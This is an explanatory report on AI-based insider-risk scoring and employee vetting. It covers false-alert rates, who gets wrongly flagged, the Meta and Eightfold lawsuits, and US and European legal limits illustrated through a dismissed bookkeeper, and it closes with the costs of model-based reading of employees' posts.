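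Reviewing the false alerts at ten minutes each would take two or three full-time analysts, which the company could still afford. The greater harm is to privacy, because 22,000 times a year someone would look into the messages or files of a person who had done nothing wrong. If the false alerts were spread randomly, 89% of harmless employees would have at least one during the year.

Combining alerts from several days helps a great deal. If the company investigated only people with alerts on at least three of ten working days, it would almost certainly investigate a thief who was active on all ten. If false alerts were random, only about 25 harmless cases a year would meet this rule, compared with 22,000 separate alerts.

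In practice, though, false alerts tend to fall on the same people, whose ordinary working patterns the software flags as unusual. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 employees have habits that cause a false alert on 30% of their days. Each of them would meet the three-day rule in about 62% of two-week periods. Together they would produce roughly 1,400 harmless cases a year, compared with about 25 from the other 9,900 employees. The rule would therefore remove nearly all the random errors, but almost all the remaining false cases would involve 1% of the staff.

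The rates from *OrgForge-IT* are harder to apply because the test was small. DeepSeek's 2.1% rate would mean escalating about 210 innocent people out of 10,000. But with one error among 48 people, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.05% to 11%, or between 5 and 1,100 people. Llama's rate would mean escalating more than 8,000, too many for an employer to investigate properly.

### Who looks unusual

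Many people have good reasons for working unusual hours. In *OrgForge-IT*, one sign of a disgruntled employee is a login between 6 and 7 in the morning or between 7 and 9 in the evening, with no other activity afterwards. A parent who checks for urgent work before waking the children would match this. DMFI replaces exact times with labels such as "working hours" and "after working hours". Unless the employer sets those hours for each person, a night technician's every shift would be labelled "after working hours".

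A personal baseline should eventually adjust to a regular night shift. It works less well for rotating shifts, or for someone whose hours change every week because they care for a sick parent. An employee who returns after four months of leave may reset a password, use a new laptop and open hundreds of documents to catch up, all in one morning. If the software compares that morning with the empty months before it, the increase in activity will look enormous.

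Disabled employees may also differ from their peers in harmless ways. Someone who uses dictation software might produce text in sudden bursts, and someone with a chronic illness might work at night after a bad day. An employer can adjust the software to allow for this, but then the security team may learn about a condition the employee had disclosed only to human resources.

Message tone can also mislead, since "You must send me the file today" may be an ordinary request from someone whose first language uses fewer polite phrases. The tests in the table include no separate error rates for second-language writers, disabled staff or carers. Employers could measure some of these differences themselves by comparing false alerts across shifts, and between people who have recently taken leave and those who have not.

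Anger at an employer often has nothing to do with theft. The simulated Tasha writes passive-aggressive messages and reads other departments' tickets, but she sends no data out of the company. In a real pay dispute, hundreds of people might write in a similar tone. Suppose 500 do, the company-wide chance of stealing data is one in 10,000, and an angry employee is five times as likely as average to do it. Reading all 500 people's messages would then find a thief in about one dispute out of four, and would also give managers a list of the people most likely to support a union.

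Whistleblowers are particularly hard to distinguish from thieves. An engineer who believes a product is unsafe may work late, open old test reports outside the current project, and copy them before writing to a regulator. A log records the same downloads whether the engineer means to warn the public or sell the reports. The software can reasonably flag the downloads, but the alert should not go to the manager whose decisions the engineer is questioning.

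Benjamin Granger, chief workplace psychologist at Qualtrics, which sells employee surveys, said in Human Resources Director's *Employee monitoring vs listening* (2026) that language models can now help employers judge how strongly staff feel about an issue and what they intend. He distinguishes "listening", which is open and reports only group themes, from monitoring, which is often secret and can lead to punishment. An insider-risk system cannot report only group themes, because its purpose is to identify individuals. But employers can still be open about what the system collects, which tends to go with better attitudes among monitored workers.

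### The lawsuit against Meta

Employers can also use logs collected for security to judge performance. Twenty-six employees sued Meta in July 2026 over its decision to lay off about 8,000 people, or 10% of its workforce. They allege that Meta scored their productivity using data from keystrokes, screen content, messages and email, according to the trade publication Human Resources Director. The suit is not about insider risk, but it involves some of the same data.

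The Next Web's *Meta sued by 26 employees who say its AI systems targeted workers* reports that the complaint also names an internal assistant called Metamate, "second brain" agents trained by employees, dashboards of each person's AI use, and performance rankings produced with the help of software. The employees say Meta used these systems to "score, rank, and select" people for dismissal, as quoted in Ars Technica's *Lawsuit claims Meta's layoff decisions were made by AI, not humans* (2026).

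They mainly object that people on protected medical or family leave could not earn these scores. Ortutay and Olson (2026) reported in *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers* that about half of the 26 had taken leave for pregnancy or caregiving. One man with a serious health condition says a manager warned him that he would be selected for layoff if he took leave. Meta replied that the claims "lack merit" and that such decisions "were and are made by people, not AI".

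Both sides' descriptions could be partly true. A manager might make the final choice after looking at a software-generated ranking, but the ranking could still have determined who was discussed.

The law firm Holland & Hart gives the example of an employee who takes twelve weeks' leave and produces less code than a colleague who worked all year. If employees' yearly output averages 100 points, with a standard deviation of 15, and the company dismisses the lowest tenth, the cut-off would be about 81. Someone who works at the average pace but is away for 12 of 52 weeks would score 77 and lose the job. Dividing output by the share of the year worked would restore the score to 100. The complaint alleges that Meta made no such adjustment, but nobody has yet established this.

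All 26 plaintiffs had taken, requested or received approval for leave, so their cases alone cannot show that leave made dismissal more likely. A better test would compare the layoff rate among everyone at Meta who had recently taken leave with the 10% rate for the whole workforce, and would have to account for differences in job and team. Meta has the data to do this, and the plaintiffs have asked for an independent audit.

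The workers may not get an audit in open court. Judge William Orrick refused to stop the layoffs in July because the workers had not shown that losing their jobs was an "irreparable harm", according to the reporter Daniel Wiessner. The judge said he might reconsider if the parties gave him evidence about whether and how Meta had used AI. In August he said that the workers were unlikely to win a longer-lasting order and that their claims probably belonged in arbitration (Miller, 2026, *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*). An arbitrator could consider the audit request, but arbitration is private, so the public might never learn how the scores worked.

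### Monitoring tools that pass data on

Monitoring software can also send information about employees to other companies. Researchers from Northeastern University, Vanderbilt University and the University of California, Berkeley tested nine common tools, including Hubstaff, Time Doctor 2 and When I Work. According to Northeastern University, they signed up as an employer, set up the software and recorded where the data went. Most of these products track hours and attendance, so the study does not show whether insider-risk systems share data in the same way.

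*Workplace monitoring platforms are sharing your data* (2026) found that all nine tools sent identifying details, such as names, email addresses or employers, to outside companies. The recipients included Google, Facebook, Microsoft and AppLovin, a mobile advertising company. Of the 121 instances the researchers counted, 76 involved managers' accounts. The tools also sent information about online activity, such as the pages a worker visited or the device they used, to 145 outside web domains. Each tool contacted between 14 and 54 of these domains.

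Some of these transfers may have ordinary purposes, since Stripe processes payments and other recipients measure how people use a website. The study shows that data left the tools but not what every recipient did with it. The Associated Press, in an article carried by ABC News, reported that the tools had shared personal details with "hundreds" of data brokers and technology companies. That seems to overstate the findings, because the 121 instances include several transfers to the same large companies, and the 145 domains received activity data that did not always include a name.

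Still, an email address makes it easy to link a work record to the rest of a person's life, because data brokers sell services that match addresses to names, homes and phone numbers. Employees would also have struggled to find out about the transfers. Only two of the nine companies named any recipients in their public documents, and both lists left out some that the researchers observed. Three of the tools could record a worker's location at any time, even when the app was in the background and potentially after the worker had clocked out.

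A leaked insider-risk score would do more damage than a leaked timesheet, since another employer might treat the score as evidence of dishonesty. A company can reduce that danger by keeping the scores on its own systems and deleting them soon after an analyst clears the person. Before buying a product, it can also repeat the researchers' test with an invented employee to see which outside companies receive the data.

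## Legal limits on private employers in the United States and Europe

An employer that buys risk scores on its staff takes on legal duties, which differ greatly between countries. Suppose Dana has kept the accounts of a furniture wholesaler for six years. The wholesaler pays a vendor to score its 600 employees from 0 to 100 every month, using public posts and credit data. In November 2026 Dana's score jumps from 24 to 83 because of three new items:

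- an unpaid debt of $4,000, which belongs to another woman with the same name
- a post complaining about unpaid overtime, on which two colleagues had commented
- a photo of Dana smoking cannabis on holiday

The wholesaler's policy is to dismiss anyone who scores above 80, and it dismisses Dana the same afternoon.

If Dana works in Texas, the wholesaler can generally dismiss her for any reason or none, unless a law forbids the reason. She has no general right to a fair decision, so to challenge a dismissal she has to find a specific rule that the wholesaler or the vendor broke.

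### When a score is a consumer report

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 is the main federal law on background checks. It covers "consumer reports", which can be any information about a person's finances, character, reputation or way of life that a "consumer reporting agency" supplies for decisions such as hiring, promoting or keeping an employee. Such an agency is a business that regularly assembles or evaluates this information to supply reports to others.

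Dana's score clearly fits this definition because the vendor gathers posts and credit records from outside the company, and the wholesaler uses the result to decide whether to keep her. If a manager had read her posts directly, the act would not apply, because no third party would have supplied a report. It is less clear whether the act applies when a vendor's software scores employees using only the employer's own logs, as some insider-risk products do.

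In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a circular, *Background Dossiers and Algorithmic Scores for Hiring, Promotion, and Other Employment Decisions*. The circular advised that a software developer could be a consumer reporting agency if it used data from other customers or public sources to score workers, even if the employer ran the software under licence. It gave the example of a phone app that scores drivers, and also mentioned scores that predict whether workers will leave or organise a union.

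The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The National Consumer Law Center counted it among 67 documents withdrawn that day (NCLC, 2025). Another was a 2021 opinion that matching records to people by name alone is not a reasonable way to ensure accuracy. That opinion would have helped Dana with the stranger's debt.

The withdrawal did not change the act, and the circular had never created rights that Dana could enforce in court. Her lawyer can still use the circular's reasoning, and a judge can accept or reject it. In *CFPB Issues Guidance With Aggressive Interpretation of FCRA Applicability to Employee Monitoring*, the employer-side law firm Ogletree Deakins conceded that applying the act to dossiers bought from third parties was "not a novel take". The withdrawal therefore matters most for software that analyses an employer's own data, and much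 less for Dana's vendor.

### Notice and the right to dispute

Before the wholesaler ordered its first report on Dana, it had to tell her in a separate document that it might order one, and get her written permission. According to the EEOC, an employer that intends to dismiss someone even partly because of a report must first give them a copy of it and a summary of their rights. After the dismissal, the employer must send a notice naming the vendor and explaining how to dispute the report.

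The wholesaler dismissed Dana without the first notice, so it almost certainly broke the act. If it did so wilfully, she can claim between $100 and $1,000 without proving any loss, or her actual losses if they are greater. She might struggle to show that she lost her job because of the missing notice, since the wholesaler could say it would have dismissed her anyway.

The notice would have given Dana a chance to say that the debt was not hers. The vendor would then have had to investigate, usually within 30 days, and correct or delete anything it could not verify. But the act sets no specific waiting period between the two notices, and many employers wait only about five working days. A careful employer would wait for the vendor's answer, but an employer could lawfully dismiss her weeks before the vendor confirmed the mistake.

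The right to dispute also works better for facts than for predictions. Dana can show that a debt belongs to someone else, but she can't easily show that a score of 83 is wrong. The act doesn't require the vendor to prove that people who score 83 steal more than people who score 24. It also lets a vendor leave out "risk scores" when someone asks to see their file, though Dana should still see hers because the employer has to give her a copy of the report it used.

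Dana can also sue the vendor if it was careless in matching the debt to her. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had matched people by first and last name to a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers. The Supreme Court held that people could claim damages in federal court for the false match only if the bureau had sent it to a third party. Dana meets that condition because the vendor sent her score to her employer. A colleague probably could not claim damages in federal court if her file contained a stranger's debt but no report had yet used it.

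Employers can avoid these duties through one exclusion in the act, which covers reports made while investigating suspected misconduct at work, or compliance with the law or with an employer's existing written policies. The exclusion does not cover inquiries into someone's creditworthiness, so the wholesaler's use of credit data weakens any argument it might make that its monthly scores check compliance with a policy. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff also read the exclusion narrowly when a health company asked about screening job applicants, according to PogoWasRight's *Background checks why 603(y) doesn't apply*.

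### Whether one consent covers every month

Under federal law, Dana's signature on her first day can probably cover 72 monthly reports over six years. The FTC's *Advisory Opinion James* (1998) concluded that an employer may get permission once for reports at any time during employment, if the disclosure is clear. The agency relied on a congressional report that described such "blanket" authorisation.

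Lisa Kelchner, a nursing-home employee of 19 years, tested that view after she lost her job for refusing to sign a blanket consent form. The district court in *Kelchner v. Sycamore Manor Health Center* (2004) noted that no court had decided the question before. A federal appeals court later sided with the employer because the act does not forbid asking for permission well in advance, according to Business Management Daily's *You can obtain blanket consent for employee credit reports at any time*. Existing staff therefore have little real choice about consenting, since an employer can dismiss those who refuse.

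California is stricter. Its law on investigative consumer reports, which cover matters such as character and reputation, requires new consent for each report during employment unless the employer suspects wrongdoing, according to SHRM. In California, Dana's employer would need her consent twelve times a year. Employees can also ask for a copy of each report, even if the employer never acts on it, according to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024), so Dana could have spotted the stranger's debt before anyone proposed to dismiss her.

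### The Eightfold lawsuit

A lawsuit filed in January 2026 tests how far the FCRA applies to AI scoring. Job applicants Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI, whose software ranks applicants for large employers. They allege that Eightfold gathers data from online sources, including social media, and sells employers reports that count as consumer reports, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026). The software allegedly gave applicants labels such as "team player" or "introvert" before anyone read their applications, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026).

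The applicants need to show that Eightfold produced consumer reports and ignored the required procedures, but they do not have to prove that the rankings were biased or wrong. At $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, a class of one million applicants could claim between $100 million and $1 billion. The National Law Review put the number of profiles in Eightfold's database at a billion, though most of those people presumably never applied through the software.

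Eightfold denies the allegations and says its platform uses data that candidates chose to share or employers provided. In April it asked the federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it sells software for employers' internal use (MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026)). In its July reply, Eightfold added that it does not compile dossiers from third-party sources or sell reports (MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026)). No ruling on the motion appears to be public.

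Dana's claim would probably survive even if Eightfold won on these grounds, because her vendor collects data from third parties. An Eightfold victory would matter more to employees scored on their own emails and logins. It would also encourage vendors to redesign their products so that the employer uploads all the data.

### Discrimination after the federal retreat

An employee who is Black or has a disability might argue that vetting scores disadvantage people like them. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act does not require an employee to prove that the employer meant to discriminate. If a practice disproportionately harms people of a particular race, sex, religion or national origin, the employer must show that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even then, the employee can win by identifying a less harmful alternative that the employer refused to adopt.

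The federal government has largely stopped bringing such cases. An executive order in April 2025 directed agencies to give adverse-impact enforcement low priority, and that September the EEOC told its staff to close nearly all pending complaints that relied on adverse impact alone. But Congress wrote the ban on this form of discrimination into Title VII in 1991, so an executive order cannot repeal it. Dana can still file a complaint with the EEOC, get its permission to sue, and go to court at her own expense.

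The claim is harder to prove without a federal investigator. Suppose the wholesaler has dismissed six of its 150 Black employees over their scores, and six of its 450 other employees. Black employees lost their jobs at three times the rate of the others, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about one time in 20. A court might well find this evidence too weak. The vendor has scores from many employers, and a larger sample could show whether the gap is due to chance.

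That is one reason to sue the vendor as well. In *Mobley v. Workday*, applicants allege that Workday's software screened out older, disabled and Black applicants at the companies that used it. The judge ruled in 2024 that Workday could be liable as those employers' agent. In June 2026 she refused to dismiss most of the claims under California law, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). The law firm Duane Morris noted that the June ruling was mainly about procedure, so it does not show that the software is biased.

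Vendors may also count as employers' agents under California's rules, according to Holland & Hart's *California's AI Hiring Rules Are Now in Effect* (2026). The federal retreat matters less in states with such rules.

### Complaints about pay and conditions

Dana's post about overtime may give her the strongest argument for getting her job back. The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together to improve their pay or working conditions, whether or not they have a union. It covers most private-sector employees but not supervisors. It usually doesn't protect a purely personal complaint, but Dana's colleagues had joined the discussion.

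The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, has applied it to very small online actions. In 2014 it ruled against Triple Play, a Connecticut sports bar that had dismissed two employees over a Facebook discussion of the owners' tax mistakes. One of them, a cook, had only clicked "Like". A federal appeals court upheld the decision the next year. Software that counts likes as evidence of hostility could therefore lead an employer to break the law.

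A score makes the case unusually hard to prove, because the board normally has to find that the employer knew about the protected activity and acted partly because of it. If the wholesaler saw only the number 83, it could say that nobody there knew of the post. Dana would reply that the vendor read the post on the wholesaler's behalf. How the board would decide is unclear, so the vendor's records of what raised the score would be essential evidence. She would have six months to file a charge, and the board could order the wholesaler to reinstate her with back pay.

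### State privacy laws

More than two dozen U.S. states forbid employers from demanding passwords to personal accounts. These laws would stop the wholesaler from making Dana log in so that it could check the rest of her posts, but they would not help her with the posts that were public.

Laws on off-duty conduct are more useful to her, but they vary a lot. New York protects legal recreation and some political activity outside work. Colorado protects lawful off-duty activities in general, with exceptions for conflicts of interest and real job requirements. But in *Coats v. Dish Network* (2015), Colorado's supreme court upheld the dismissal of a man with quadriplegia who used medical cannabis at home, because the drug was still illegal under federal law. Since 2024 California has barred most employers from penalising off-duty cannabis use, so the holiday photo would be an unlawful reason to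 dismiss Dana there. The state's limits on credit checks could also rule out part of the credit data.

### Automated dismissals in California and other states

On 30 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Senate Bill 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act. Newsom had vetoed a version in 2025, objecting that its notice rules would burden businesses that used harmless tools, according to HR Dive. The new law applies from 1 July 2027, too late for Dana. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) would change a similar case after that date in several ways:

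1. The employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone.
2. If it relies primarily on the system's output, a human must corroborate the decision. If the reviewer cannot do so, or finds the output inaccurate or misleading, the employer may not use it.
3. The employer must give the employee a written notice that it relied primarily on such a system, with a human contact.
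4. The employee may ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of their own data that the system used.

The wholesaler's rule of dismissing everyone who scores above 80 would be illegal. But the human reviewer may check the decision against the same data that produced the score. Someone who compares Dana's 83 with the vendor's file, for example, would find the $4,000 debt and might consider the score confirmed.

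An employer could also claim that the score was only one factor among many. The law partly deals with this claim. Once someone shows that the employer used an automated system, the employer has to prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

The California legislature weakened the No Robo Bosses Act before passing it. According to *McNerney Introduces No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, the bill would originally have banned the use of personal information to predict what workers will do. That would have outlawed most insider-risk scores. The final text bans predictions only where the employer uses them against workers for exercising their legal rights. The amendments also removed workers' rights to 12 months of data and to sue for damages under the law. Employees must instead rely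 on the state's labour commissioner or a public prosecutor, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation.

Larger businesses that use technology to replace, or largely replace, human judgement in decisions such as dismissal must comply with a separate set of California privacy rules from January 2027. Newsom also signed a law restricting AI surveillance that infers workers' emotions (Xinhua, *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks*, 2026).

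Colorado has replaced its broad AI law with one that has narrower notice duties and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026). Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell employees when they use AI in employment decisions, including dismissal. The federal government is trying to override state AI laws, but Epstein Becker Green describes that effort as slow and politically difficult.

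### Monitoring under Bărbulescu v. Romania

Dana would have much stronger protection in Germany. A business with more than ten employees generally needs a reason related to a person's capability or conduct, or to pressing business needs, to dismiss someone who has worked there for over six months. Courts allow dismissal on strong suspicion of serious misconduct, but the employer must have objective facts to support the suspicion and must hear the employee's side first. The wholesaler has not heard Dana's side or identified anything it suspects her of doing.

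She could also rely on the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life in 46 countries, including the United Kingdom. The leading case on monitoring at work began in 2007, when a Romanian company dismissed Bogdan Bărbulescu, an engineer in its sales department. He had set up a Yahoo Messenger account at the company's request to answer customers. The company recorded his messages for about a week and confronted him with a 45-page transcript, which included messages to his brother and fiancée about his health and sex life.

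In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled 11–6 that Romania's courts had failed to protect his privacy. It told national courts to consider:

- whether the employer gave clear notice of the monitoring in advance
- how much it monitored, for how long, and how many people saw the results
- whether it had legitimate reasons, which must be weightier for reading content
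- whether a less intrusive method would have worked
- what the consequences were for the employee
- whether there were adequate safeguards

The wholesaler does badly on most of these. It scores all 600 employees indefinitely, without suspecting any of them, and dismisses people based on their scores. It could have protected its money by requiring a second person to approve large payments. In its favour, Dana's posts were public, so reading them is less intrusive than reading private messages. But the court has also held that systematically collecting public information about someone can interfere with their private life.

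Covert monitoring can be lawful in Europe when an employer already suspects wrongdoing. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), a supermarket manager had noticed large stock losses and installed hidden cameras over the tills, which caught employees stealing during the ten days they ran. The European Court of Human Rights accepted the surveillance by 14 votes to 3, even though the employees had not been warned about the hidden cameras. The short, targeted investigation was easier to justify than permanent monitoring of all employees would have been.

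### Consent and access under the GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, applies directly to the wholesaler and its vendor. They need a legal basis for every use of Dana's data. Her signed consent will rarely provide one, because consent must be freely given and regulators consider that employees can seldom refuse an employer without fearing the consequences. In Kelchner's case, an American court allowed a dismissal for refusing consent, whereas under the GDPR the threat of dismissal would make the consent invalid.

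The wholesaler would more likely claim a "legitimate interest" in preventing theft. It would have to show that the scoring is necessary for that purpose and that Dana's interests do not outweigh its own. Evidence that the scores predict theft would matter, because scores that don't predict theft can't be necessary to prevent it. The EU's data protection authorities advised in 2017 that employers should not screen employees' social media profiles "on a generalised basis". Stricter rules apply to data about health, religion, political opinions and union membership, unless people have clearly chosen to make that data public.

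The wholesaler must also tell Dana what data it collects, why, and where the data came from. If it buys the data from the vendor, it generally must tell her within a month. She can ask for a copy of her data at any time and have mistakes corrected, so she could have found the stranger's debt long before her dismissal. If there is a works council (an elected body of employees), German law also gives the council a say over technology that monitors staff.

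The penalties can be large. In a 2020 case that did not involve AI, Hamburg's data protection authority fined the clothing company H&M €35.3 million for keeping detailed notes on employees at a service centre in Nuremberg. Managers had recorded employees' illnesses, family problems and religious beliefs, and used some of the notes in decisions about the employees' jobs.

### The SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR generally forbids decisions with legal or similarly serious effects that rest solely on automated processing. It allows exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. Companies that sell scores used to argue that the bank or employer buying the score made the decision. The buyer could answer that its own staff made the final choice, so neither was responsible under Article 22.

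The EU's Court of Justice closed this gap in December 2023. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, had given a woman a poor score, and a bank refused her a loan. SCHUFA told her the score and generally how scoring works, but not how much weight each factor carried. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter, perform or end a contract.

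The court's reasoning should cover Dana because her employment is based on a contract, although the court has not yet applied it to an employee's risk score. The wholesaler draws strongly on the score, since it dismisses everyone above 80. The vendor would therefore be making the decision and would need one of the exceptions. It could not rely on consent, and scoring holiday photos is hard to justify as necessary for a bookkeeper's contract. The vendor would have a better defence if an informed manager had looked into Dana's case and often overruled high scores.

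The court went further in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), about a woman who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. It held that people in her position have a right to understand which of their data the company used and how, and that sending them a complicated formula is not enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides what to disclose. Dana could use this right to learn that the debt had raised her score.

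The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but relaxed its version of Article 22 in a 2025 act. Companies there have more freedom to make automated decisions, provided they tell people, let them respond and offer human review.

### The AI Act and its delayed dates

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the software itself. It classes an AI system as high-risk if it is intended for decisions about promotion or dismissal, or for monitoring and evaluating employees' performance and behaviour. The Act exempts some systems that perform only minor tasks from this category, but not systems that profile individuals, such as the one that scores Dana.

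The vendor will have to manage risks, check the quality of its data, document how the system works and design it so that people can oversee it. The wholesaler will have to assign trained staff to supervise the system and inform employees and their representatives before using it. Someone in Dana's position will be able to ask for an explanation of the system's role in the decision.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for employment and other listed uses. An employee dismissed in November 2026 would therefore be unable to rely on them.

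The act's bans have applied since 2 February 2025. One forbids using AI to infer emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. A company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover. The European Commission interprets the ban as covering inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or typing rhythm, but not from the text of a message. Under that reading, the vendor could still rate the anger in Dana's post, but not in her voice on a work call.

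Another ban covers "social scoring", which means rating people over time on their social behaviour or personal traits and then treating them badly in an unrelated context, or out of proportion to what they did. Dismissing a bookkeeper partly because of a holiday photo looks close to social scoring. An employer would argue that judging honesty is relevant when the job involves handling money. Regulators have not settled which kinds of employee vetting the ban covers.

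The act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a company runs them, so software that a defence contractor uses only to vet people with access to state secrets could fall outside it. If the contractor also used the software to assess canteen staff for ordinary theft, the act would apply to that use. The human rights convention has no such general exclusion for national security, so governments must still justify intrusions on private life.

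### Employers' duties to prevent harm

Employers argue that the law also punishes them for missing warning signs. Under the doctrine of negligent retention, an American employer may have to pay damages if it kept an employee it knew, or should have known, was dangerous. Honeywell rehired Randy Landin after he served a prison term for strangling a colleague. He later harassed and threatened other colleagues, and in 1988 he killed one of them, Kathleen Nesser, at her home. In *Yunker v. Honeywell* (1993), a Minnesota appeals court allowed her family's claim for negligent retention to proceed.

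*More Employers Try Continuous Background Screening* (Maurer, 2018) reports that by 2018, when Uber announced continuous checks on its drivers, employers were already arguing that hiring checks go out of date. Only 11% of organisations rescreened their staff at the time. Some employers also have specific legal duties. American banks, for example, generally need permission to employ anyone convicted of a crime of dishonesty, so they have good reason to look for new convictions.

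But the Honeywell case turned on threats at work, which managers could have learned about without searching anyone's posts. None of these duties clearly requires a general risk score. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, tells clients in *How Much Do You Really Want to Know About Your Employees* that there is no empirical evidence that continuous screening benefits them. An employer is therefore unlikely to be negligent for declining to buy it.

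Buying a continuous monitoring service can increase an employer's risk of liability. If an employer receives 30 alerts a month and ignores them, someone later harmed by an employee can argue that the employer had been warned. Bloomberg Law's *Employers Need to Grasp Risks of Continuous Monitoring Services* suggests that employers limit who receives alerts and have someone verify each one independently. Following this advice means paying for enough reviewers, which weakens the case for collecting alerts about minor matters.

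Employers also object that advance notice gives a dishonest employee time to copy files or move money. This is a serious concern for an accountant with access to bank accounts. The wholesaler could keep Dana on full pay and limit her access for a few days while she responds, although a long suspension might itself count as an adverse action under the FCRA.

European law recognises security duties too, but tends to tie them to particular jobs. A 2022 directive on critical services such as energy and transport allows background checks on people in sensitive roles, provided the checks are proportionate and strictly limited to what is necessary. The GDPR requires companies to protect personal data, which may justify logging who opens customers' files. Employers would find it much harder to justify reading a bookkeeper's personal social media posts under either law.

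### What Dana can do in each system

| Law | What Dana must learn from the employer or vendor | What she may see | What she may correct | What she may challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, Fair Credit Reporting Act | That the employer may order reports; notices before and after dismissal | The report used; the vendor's file, except risk scores | Wrong or incomplete facts | Missing consent or notices, and careless errors, but not the decision itself |
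| US, discrimination and labour law | Nothing about the score | Evidence obtained during a case | No separate right | Bias, adverse impact, or punishment for joint complaints about work |
| California, investigative reports | Each new report, with a request for consent | A copy on request, even without a dismissal | Wrong or incomplete facts | Missing consent or notice |
| California, SB 947, from July 2027 | That the employer relied primarily on an automated system | A description of her data | No separate right, but the employer may not use output its reviewer finds inaccurate | Lack of human corroboration, through the labour commissioner |
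| European Convention on Human Rights | Normally, advance notice of monitoring | Depends on national law | Depends on national law | Disproportionate monitoring, first in national courts |
| EU, GDPR | What data they use, its source and purpose, and any automated decision | Her data and a clear explanation of the score | Wrong or incomplete data | Unlawful scoring or automated dismissal, before a regulator or court |
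| EU, AI Act, from December 2027 | That a high-risk system is in use | An explanation of its role in the decision | No separate right | Breaches of the act, through a regulator |

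## How more capable AI could widen vetting

Most federal agencies have avoided searching employees' social media partly because they lacked the people and expertise to collect and review the material, as ClearanceJobs noted. The Pentagon's inspector general found a similar shortage in the oversight of academic research, with only two people to check more than 27,000 awards for foreign ties, according to Navy Times (2026). If each worked 1,800 hours a year and did nothing else, they could spend about eight minutes on each award. Language models can now do the reading for very little money, so the shortage of staff no longer limits vetting as it did.

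### The cost of reading a million people's posts

Suppose an employee writes 100 public posts a month, averaging 50 words each. That is 5,000 words, or about 6,700 tokens, the fragments of words by which AI companies charge. Instructions on what to look for might add 3,300 tokens, and the model might write a 500-token summary. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the price of that model, one of the strongest available, as $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. One employee's posts would therefore cost ten cents a month:

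10,000 × $8/1,000,000 + 500 × $40/1,000,000 = $0.08 + $0.02 = $0.10

For a million employees, that comes to $1.2 million a year. Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller model, would do the same reading for about $75,000 at the batch rates in Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing*, but would probably make more mistakes. Reading text has become a minor expense, though these figures aren't directly comparable with the $100 to $500 per investigation that Congress heard about in 2016. That amount covered more than reading, and the new estimate leaves out images, video and the work of finding the right accounts.

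Human review has not become cheaper in the same way. For *Beyond Memorization* (2023), a study of what models can infer, Staab, Vero and colleagues spent about 112 hours labelling 520 Reddit profiles by hand, or about 13 minutes per profile. The table uses that time, a cost of $60 an hour and two flag rates. The higher rate, 6%, is roughly what five federal agencies found when they checked small businesses' research proposals for foreign risks. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Flag More Than 1,700 Possible Foreign Risks in Research* reports more than 1,700 possible risks in over 28,000 proposals, which is about 6% if no proposal had more than one. The lower rate, 0.4%, is close to the federal vetting programme's monthly average for actionable alerts in late 2025.

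| For a million employees, per year | 6% flagged each month | 0.4% flagged each month |
|---|---|---|
| Flags to review | 720,000 | 48,000 |
| Full-time reviewers | 87 | 6 |
| Cost of human review | $9.4 million | $0.6 million |
| Cost of reading, Claude Fable 5.2 | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |
| Cost of reading, Claude Haiku 4.5 | $75,000 | $75,000 |

Human reviewers cost about eight times as much as the stronger model at the higher rate, but half as much at the lower rate. At the lower rate, an agency could also probably find six reviewers.

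Thirteen minutes per flag is also optimistic. The profiles in the study had about 11 comments each, and nobody had to confirm who owned the account or ask that person for an explanation. If a proper review took an hour, the higher flag rate would require 400 reviewers and $43 million a year. An agency that could not afford this might spend one minute on each flag, which would cost $720,000 a year. It could still say a human had reviewed every case, but the model would in effect be making most of the decisions.

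### Guessing traits from ordinary posts

Staab and colleagues asked nine language models to guess eight traits from the Reddit profiles: age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, income, location and place of birth. GPT-4 did best, agreeing with the human labellers 85.5% of the time. Its first guess was right for 98% of the labels on sex and 62.5% of those on income. In one example, GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne based on a comment about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", a common manoeuvre there.

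The labellers never asked the Reddit users for the true answers, so the 85.5% measures how often the model agreed with careful human guesses. The comments also came from forums where people tend to reveal personal details. But the models in the study are now old, and the larger ones did better than the smaller ones, so current models can probably infer more.

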